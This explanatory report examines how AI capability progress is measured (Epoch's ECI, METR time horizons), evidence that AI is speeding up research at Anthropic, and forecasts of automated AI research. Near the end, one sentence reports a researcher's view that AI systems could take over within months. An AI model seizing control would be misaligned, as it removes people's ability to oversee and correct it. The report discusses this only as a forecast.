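Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
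|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

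Epoch's two rates describe two kinds of model over overlapping periods. The non-reasoning models improved unevenly, gaining about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and about 11 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is too uncertain to make the first figure reliable, but progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up in 2024. Reasoning training may therefore not fully explain the faster progress.

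### Would progress look faster on another scale?

Lewis objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. A higher score still generally means a better model. Without equal units, however, whether progress is "twice as fast" or "exponential" depends as much on the chosen scale as on AI itself.

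The function σ sets the spacing of ECI scores. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. On a straight-line scale, the first gain would be three times the second. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the benchmark data about as well as σ does, so the data give little reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

The same series can look very different on different scales. In the table, an imaginary model's 50% time horizon doubles every year, and its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier worked example (*b* = 0.6).

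| Year | 50% horizon | Doublings so far | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 23% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 5 | 86% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 6 | 92% |

Progress accelerates in the second column, is steady in the third and slows after year 3 in the last. Real data behave similarly. Lewis found that models' raw scores on METR's tasks rise roughly linearly, by about 6 percentage points per doubling.

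Fogelson and colleagues describe two programmers who would disagree about progress because they want different things from an agent. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. This programmer will see less and less difference between models as success approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at a given error rate, and that length has no upper limit.

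Lewis thinks the exponential trend in METR's chart may come from how the time people need grows with a task's difficulty. If each step up in difficulty doubles that time, and models improve by one step a year, their horizon will double every year. Lewis also points out that it would be odd to treat capability as proportional to the horizon. METR's estimate more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the ten weeks between them would have brought more progress than all earlier work in AI, from the first computers onward.

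This is a good argument against reading "exponential" as a fact about intelligence. It applies less to the time horizon itself, because a minute of skilled work is a real unit that someone has to pay for. Lewis accepts that the link between scores and human time is a finding rather than a definition, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress.

The objection is also weaker against a sudden break in trend. Suppose a score rises by 6 points a year until a certain date and by 14 afterward. Redrawing the chart on another smooth scale changes both slopes, but at the break it changes them by the same factor, because the score is the same just before and just after that date. The second slope is therefore still 2.3 times the first. A change of scale could create the break only if the scale had a kink at that score.

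Lewis suspects that it does. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in math, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's chart may have a similar problem. Its shortest tasks, the single steps in SWAA, make up about the easiest quarter of the suite, and scores began to rise faster around when models moved on to the longer HCAST tasks. If so, the two measures share a flaw and don't confirm each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that Epoch used as a cross-check, showed no acceleration.

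Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and the sharper benchmarks could equally be measuring a real change. Progress probably did speed up in 2024, since reasoning models changed how developers trained AI and arrived at about the right time. The exact ratio of 14 to 6 is less reliable.

### From more compute to longer horizons

Developers have trained their largest models with about five times as much computation each year, and a short calculation shows how this could produce exponential growth in time horizons. Fogelson and colleagues start from the observation that a model's error rate *e* falls as a power of its training compute *K*, so that *e* is proportional to *K*<sup>−*a*</sup>. By the compounding-error formula, the number of steps a model can complete is inversely proportional to *e*, so it grows as *K*<sup>*a*</sup>. If compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, the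 horizon grows by a factor of *g*<sup>*a*</sup> every year. That is exponential growth, and its doubling time in years is

ln 2 / (*a* · ln *g*)

The calculation correctly predicts exponential growth, but the predicted growth is too slow. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much training compute, *a* is about 0.15. With compute growing fivefold a year, the horizon would double only once every 2.8 years, whereas METR found that it doubled about every seven months over the long run. Better training methods also let developers get more out of the same chips, but even if those methods tripled the effect of compute every year, the doubling time would still be 1.7 years.

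The power may be much larger for horizons than for single errors. In a 2025 analysis cited by Fogelson and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues related METR's horizons directly to training compute and found a power law, though they inferred some of the horizons from benchmark scores. A seven-month doubling time and fivefold annual growth in compute would imply a power of about 0.74. That figure includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same years, such as training methods and the software around the model. It also includes agents' growing ability to correct their own mistakes, which is not part of the compounding-error formula.

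If the relationship holds, a slowdown in compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year would make the doubling time 2.3 times as long, increasing it from seven months to 16.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks probably explains much of the speed-up after 2024, and it can produce a burst of progress that later fades. When developers began to train reasoning models, they could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips because it started as a small share of training compute. Suppose that share was 1% in one year, 10% the next and 50% the year after, while total training compute grew fivefold each year. Reinforcement learning would then get 50 times as much compute in the first step and 25 times as much in the second. Developers couldn't repeat those increases in its share, and if it stayed at half, reinforcement learning would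 get only five times as much compute in the third step.

Extra computation on each answer brings diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues describe that when a checker can pick out a correct attempt, the logarithm of the success rate often moves toward zero as a power of the number of attempts. For example, if one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and the power is one half, four attempts succeed 61% of the time, 16 succeed 78% and 64 succeed 88%. Each step takes four times as much computation and brings a smaller gain. Fogelson and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Ord found sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon. A developer pays to train each model once, but users pay for extra computation every time they ask a question.

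### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI itself is the remaining driver. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

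A simple model shows how sensitive such estimates are to their assumptions. Economists often treat output as a product of its inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If code has a power of one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. If the power is one quarter, the researcher is only 1.7 times as productive. And if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, so even with a power of one half, productivity only doubles.

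When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on chips and data. Linch (2026) adds in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so AI must do much more than double the pace of research work to double overall progress. Linch argues that thinking twice as fast would not have let the physicists at Los Alamos build the atomic bomb in half the time.

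METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside look at this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

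METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

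When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Epoch's public scores show that the smaller figure depends heavily on which model marks the break. Scores rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5, a 1.4-fold acceleration. GPT-5 came out two months before GPT-5 Pro, and their scores differ by only 0.3 points. If GPT-5 marks the break instead, the gain is just under 15 points a year on both sides, with no acceleration.

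Anthropic's unreleased models therefore matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after, but thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included. There may also have been both a jump and a speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also matches METR's chart quite well. A jump from building a larger model raises the average rate of progress for a while, but the next year's progress won't include a similar gain unless Anthropic makes another jump.

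METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. METR reached its guess partly by elimination, as it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

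METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". A large speed-up is still possible if AI does the coding and monitoring while people choose the experiments, which fits what OpenAI's staff described.

Outsiders can't check the central conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made them to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

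The redactions matter most for the question of what could slow progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's finding is also relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, but had not seen the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that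 Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The evidence favors a real acceleration at Anthropic, but the estimate of 1.9 is too precise. It comes from benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated. It also compares average rates at different levels of capability, so Lewis's objection applies to it more than to a sudden break. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is a reason not to extend it to real work.

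### Chips, power and money

Compute can't keep growing fivefold a year forever. If it did so for four more years while the cost and energy of each calculation fell by 30% a year, spending and power use would grow 3.5-fold a year. If a training run cost $1 billion and drew 100 megawatts at the start, one four years later would cost $150 billion and draw 15 gigawatts, about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. A company could spread the work over several sites, but it would still need the electricity and the money.

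Fogelson and colleagues expect compute to keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. So far, revenue has. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd had data for. The last two rates exceed the 3.5-fold growth in the example.

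The growth rate is rising partly because the faster-growing company earns an increasing share of the revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. If two companies have revenues of 10 and 1 and grow threefold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Once the faster company earns most of the revenue, the total can grow no faster than that company does, and that company's growth may slow as it runs out of new customers.

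AI help with research could make up for some of the lost growth in compute. If compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, better methods would have to make it 2.5 times as effective every year to make up the full difference, on top of the gains developers already make. Researchers would also have to find those methods with fewer chips for experiments than they would have had with faster growth.

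### Why an S-curve can look exponential

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. If *E* is the value that exponential growth would have reached and *L* is the ceiling, the standard S-curve has the value

*y* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*)

Rearranging this gives 1 − *y*/*E* = *y*/*L*, so the curve's percentage shortfall below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential.

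The table starts from a horizon of about 12 hours that doubles every four months.

| Months later | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 | 24 hours | 23 hours | 21 hours |
| 8 | 48 hours | 46 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 | 96 hours | 88 hours | 65 hours |
| 16 | 192 hours | 161 hours | 98 hours |
| 24 | 768 hours | 434 hours | 159 hours |

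METR's estimates for the newest models can easily be off by a factor of two. An S-curve falls to half the exponential's value only when it reaches half its ceiling, which is also when its growth stops speeding up. Even the 200-hour ceiling would take about 16 months to show clearly in a single estimate. Several estimates together would reveal it sooner, but only if their errors were independent, and estimates based on the same tasks share many errors. Unsurprisingly, Moss found that several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well.

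A curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the logarithm follows an S-curve from two seconds up to a working year of 2,000 hours. Its midpoint is about 63 minutes, which frontier models passed in early 2025. Growth would then be past its turning point, but the horizon could still grow about 1,900-fold from that midpoint.

A single curve may be the wrong model, because base models and reasoning training can improve at different rates. Suppose better base models double the horizon every seven months, and reasoning training adds six more doublings over three years and then stops adding any. The horizon would double every 3.2 months during those three years, and a line fitted to that period would show steady, fast exponential growth. Afterward the doubling time would return to seven months, but the horizon would stay 64 times as long as it would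 have been without reasoning training, which equals three and a half years of growth at the slower rate.

METR's November 2026 figures showed no sign of such a return, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. But a slowdown that had just begun would not be visible yet. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the horizon would take more than seven months to fall to half the length the faster trend predicts.

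## When do forecasts expect human-comparable performance?

If METR's trend continues, models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between April 2027 and April 2028. Forecasts of fully automated AI research mostly fall between 2027 and the mid-2030s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the automation of every human occupation at 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in what forecasters count as human-comparable.

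### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast needs a current time horizon *H*, a target length *T* and a doubling time *d*:

months needed = *d* · log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*H*)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two lengths. In April 2026 the frontier time horizon was about 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could measure reliably. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. Those doublings would take about 12 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 24 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months.

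| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | May 2028 | May 2030 |

GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, reportedly finishes week-long tasks, so the faster column looks more accurate so far. All these dates are for a 50% success rate on well-defined software tasks that a program can score.

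### What each uncertainty adds

If an error or a stricter requirement changes the horizon by a factor of *k*, the date moves by *d* · log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) months. The factors below, taken from earlier sections, are the error that would result if METR's testers were all unusually slow or fast, the ratio of GPT-5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, and Naam's ratio of benchmark horizons to OpenAI's internal ones.

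| Change | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the starting horizon | 2.3 | 4 months either way | 8 months either way |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5.5 | 9 months later | 17 months later |
| Real work instead of benchmark tasks | 33 | 18 months later | 35 months later |

Forecasting 80% success on real month-long tasks means applying the last two rows together. That moves the date to July 2029 on the faster trend and August 2032 on the slower one. For year-long tasks, the dates become August 2030 and September 2034. The combined discount is about 180-fold, but it delays the dates by only two to four and a half years, because steady exponential growth closes even a very large gap fairly quickly.

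The discount for real work could shrink as tasks get longer. Part of it probably comes from METR timing newcomers, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own systems. If a newcomer needs 16 hours to learn a system, a job that takes an insider two hours takes the newcomer 18, nine times as long, but a job that takes an insider a month takes the newcomer only about 10% longer. The part of the discount that comes from vague or impossible requests would remain, however good the models got.

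It is less clear that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons will shrink. METR's choice of curve may exaggerate the gap, and agents that catch more of their own mistakes would reduce it. But in the rough horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates, the 50% horizon went from about four times the 80% horizon in March 2026 to eight times in October.

Those OpenAI figures can also be extrapolated without a discount for real work. The 50% horizon was 2 hours and 13 minutes in October and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in mid-2029. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes and had been doubling about every 23 months, so it would not reach a working month until 2044. The 2044 date rests on very rough figures, but it shows that slow growth in reliability would change the forecast date far more than any one-time correction to the starting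 level.

The choice of target matters most. Moving it from a working week to a working year adds 5.6 doublings, or 20 to 40 months, which is more than any row in the table. Better measurements could settle the other uncertainties, but not which target to use. An AI that can complete week-long tasks may be able to replace a contractor who takes on small, well-defined jobs, but it isn't obvious that any task length is enough to replace someone who runs a research program and learns from it along the way.

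### The AI Futures Model

A constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The most detailed public attempt to include it is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, how much AI already speeds up programming, and how quickly AI is gaining "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The forecasters give a range for each uncertain input. The software then runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and the result is a spread of dates for several milestones:

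- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

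The first version expressed the requirement for an Automated Coder as an 80% time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

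Kokotajlo's date is earlier than a constant doubling time would give. METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour in February 2026, about 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At four months each, the doublings would finish in autumn 2029. But in the model, later doublings can be quicker. The 11 doublings would take 27 months and end in mid-2028 if each took 10% less time than the one before, or take 74 months and end in 2032 if each took 10% more.

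This setting is a serious weakness in any forecast based on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing this setting alone could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the right value for the setting.

By August 2026 the forecasters gave more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the calculation subtracts one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This growth would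 take 13 months if the August uplift was 4 and 26 months if it was 1.5, so uncertainty about how much AI helps today shifts the forecast by about a year.

The resulting distributions have a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader that growth in computing power and staff slows in later years. If the milestones don't arrive during the present rapid expansion, they could take much longer.

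### The November 2026 forecast

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. The biggest reason was the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that they calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In their model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%.

All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, with reported medians between May and November. They give a 35–65% chance that a TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the forecasters themselves want companies to pause. They reached these views by comparing several methods:

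| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations from the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

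The first method keeps the model's old inputs but discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the estimate is right, but the estimate is very uncertain, and the remaining simulations are ones the forecasters considered very unlikely three months earlier. When a noisy measurement gives a surprising result, the truth usually lies between that result and the earlier expectation. Also requiring the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date.

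The agreement among the methods is also weaker support than it looks, because most of them depend on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its automation figures or its employees' estimates. If the company's progress since late 2025 came partly from a single jump to a larger model, several forecasts in the table would be too early for the same reason.

### METR's simpler model

METR's simpler model came out in February 2026, before most of this evidence. Thomas Kwa, who built it in about 15 hours, based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the number of adjustable inputs from 33 to eight. It doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development.

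The first of its two equations describes how quickly software gets more efficient:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))<sup>*α*</sup> · *C*<sup>*ζ*</sup> · *S*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *S* is software efficiency, *S*′ is its rate of growth, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labor is effectively multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labor and computing power each contribute, and *β* sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

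The second equation links efficiency back to automation:

*f* = σ(*v* · (ln(*CS*) − ln *E*))

The product *CS* is "effective compute", computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the same S-shaped function Epoch AI uses. The speed of automation depends on *v*. To go from 50% of tasks to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e<sup>1/*v*</sup>. METR estimates that this factor is between about 4.5 and 67.

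A rough calculation shows how much that range matters. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of METR's range for January 2026, to 99% takes about five steps of the size just described. If growth stayed at 13-fold a year, those steps would take three years with the easiest value of *v* and more than eight with the hardest, so automation would reach 99% between early 2029 and mid-2034.

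In the full model, harder-to-find improvements and slower growth in computing power delay the date, while automation brings it forward. The median date is 2032, and most simulations reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s. Only *v* and *β* have a large effect on the date. Even a *β* of 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to about 2034.

Labor's share of research matters little, even though 99% automation makes human labor go a hundred times as far. With middle values for the inputs, *α* is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in effective labor speeds up research only about 2.7-fold. Growth in computing power contributes more, and the forecast would be much later if that growth stopped.

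Kwa made several choices that should delay the date. In his model, AI never automates every task, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for the ones that still need people. The AI Futures Model eventually allows all coding to be automated. Another of Kwa's choices should make the date earlier, because his equation lets ever more computing power compensate for a fixed number of researchers. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but he thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Progress could stall if growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and companies find nothing new to scale up.

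### How automated is AI research already?

METR's median and the November forecasts are five years apart, mostly because of different views on how much AI was already contributing in late 2026. Cotra argues that it must be contributing a great deal. Better software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace might require software to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of software improvement grows with the square root of labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

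Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift can be so large. Ten people get less than ten times as much done as one person, and Tadepalli's figures imply that output grows with roughly the square root of headcount. Making every researcher seven times as fast would then increase output as much as having 49 times as many researchers. If Anthropic's AI models provided that speedup, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the models, but Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would disagree.

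OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests a much smaller effect: by the same rule, giving up 40% of headcount for frontier AI implies a speedup of only about 1.3. But Tadepalli notes that the question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with no AI. The answer therefore excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full speedup must be larger.

Both answers can be used in METR's simpler model, which assumes that if people are willing to lose a share *f* of the staff, AI can do that share of the work. A sevenfold speedup would put *f* at 98%, so AI would almost have reached the 2032 milestone. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The OpenAI survey puts *f* at 40%, within the range that METR assumed for January. Starting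 from 40% in November 2026, the rough calculation gives a date in mid-2032, or somewhat earlier after allowing for GPT-5.2's help.

If AI's contribution is smaller than METR guessed, something else must explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a major cause. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive. Tadepalli cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. The OpenAI survey implies a labor speedup that adds a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. Multiplying the two gives a little under 1.4, which is about what METR found across all developers but well below the 1.9 it found for Anthropic.

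Google's return to the frontier is another reason to doubt that internal AI researchers are already decisive. Its new Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If internal AI researchers were decisive, the companies with the best ones should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli accepts that these companies may still lead with unreleased models.

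The most precise forecasts for 2027 therefore need more support than one company's redacted data, but a Superhuman AI Researcher that year is still a serious possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance not far below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

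### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

Broader groups of experts have given much later dates, though the best-known figures predate the first reasoning models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

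When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later. The two questions should have had similar answers, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. They may have thought of essays and programs when asked about "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation". In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

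The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks experts the same kinds of question. In late 2025, its members gave an average probability of just under 25% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and condenses years of research into days or weeks. Because the scenario requires several achievements, a forecaster could consider it unlikely and still expect automated programming well before 2030.

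In 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where the public makes forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in the early 2030s. To qualify, a system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. Because of the assembly task, an AI that could take over all research at Anthropic could still fail for lack of a capable robot hand.

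Prices in prediction markets, where people bet money, are also hard to read as probabilities when the date is distant. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in nine years is worth only about 70 cents today, so a price of 70 cents could mean near certainty instead of a 70% chance. And traders who expect superintelligence may doubt that their winnings will be much use to them.

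### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against short timelines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out around a central steam engine.

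Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's test scores are a poor guide to when it will do a job. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further. They expect people to spend more of their time specifying and supervising what AI does, and they don't regard human-level AI as a single threshold that would change everything at once.

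The argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies. Those companies can try a new agent the day it is ready, their staff want to use it, and no regulator has to approve it for internal research. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, that speedup could come before most of the economy has changed.

The slower process could still limit what comes next, because to become better than top experts at everything, AI needs experience in fields where results are slow and hard to check. Someone designing a cancer trial, for example, may wait years to learn whether the design was good. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck of this kind is plausible and points out that METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence against it. The two camps disagree most about the step from SAR to TED-AI, which Lifland and colleagues think could take only months.

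### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Forecasts depend heavily on which milestone counts as human-comparable, even within a single source, where the general outlook on AI stays the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

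A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten estimates a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is its definition of artificial general intelligence. According to one reader's summary, in the central scenario AI would be doing half of such jobs less than ten years after reaching that ability.

| Source | Earlier or easier milestone | Later or harder milestone |
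|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks: end of 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028: just under 30% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028: 35–65% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027: 25% | AI doing half of those jobs: within ten years after that |
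| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better at every task: 2047 | Every occupation automatable: 2116 |

By contrast, forecasters who use the same definition can give fairly close estimates. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat above 50%, and Mowshowitz puts it somewhat below.

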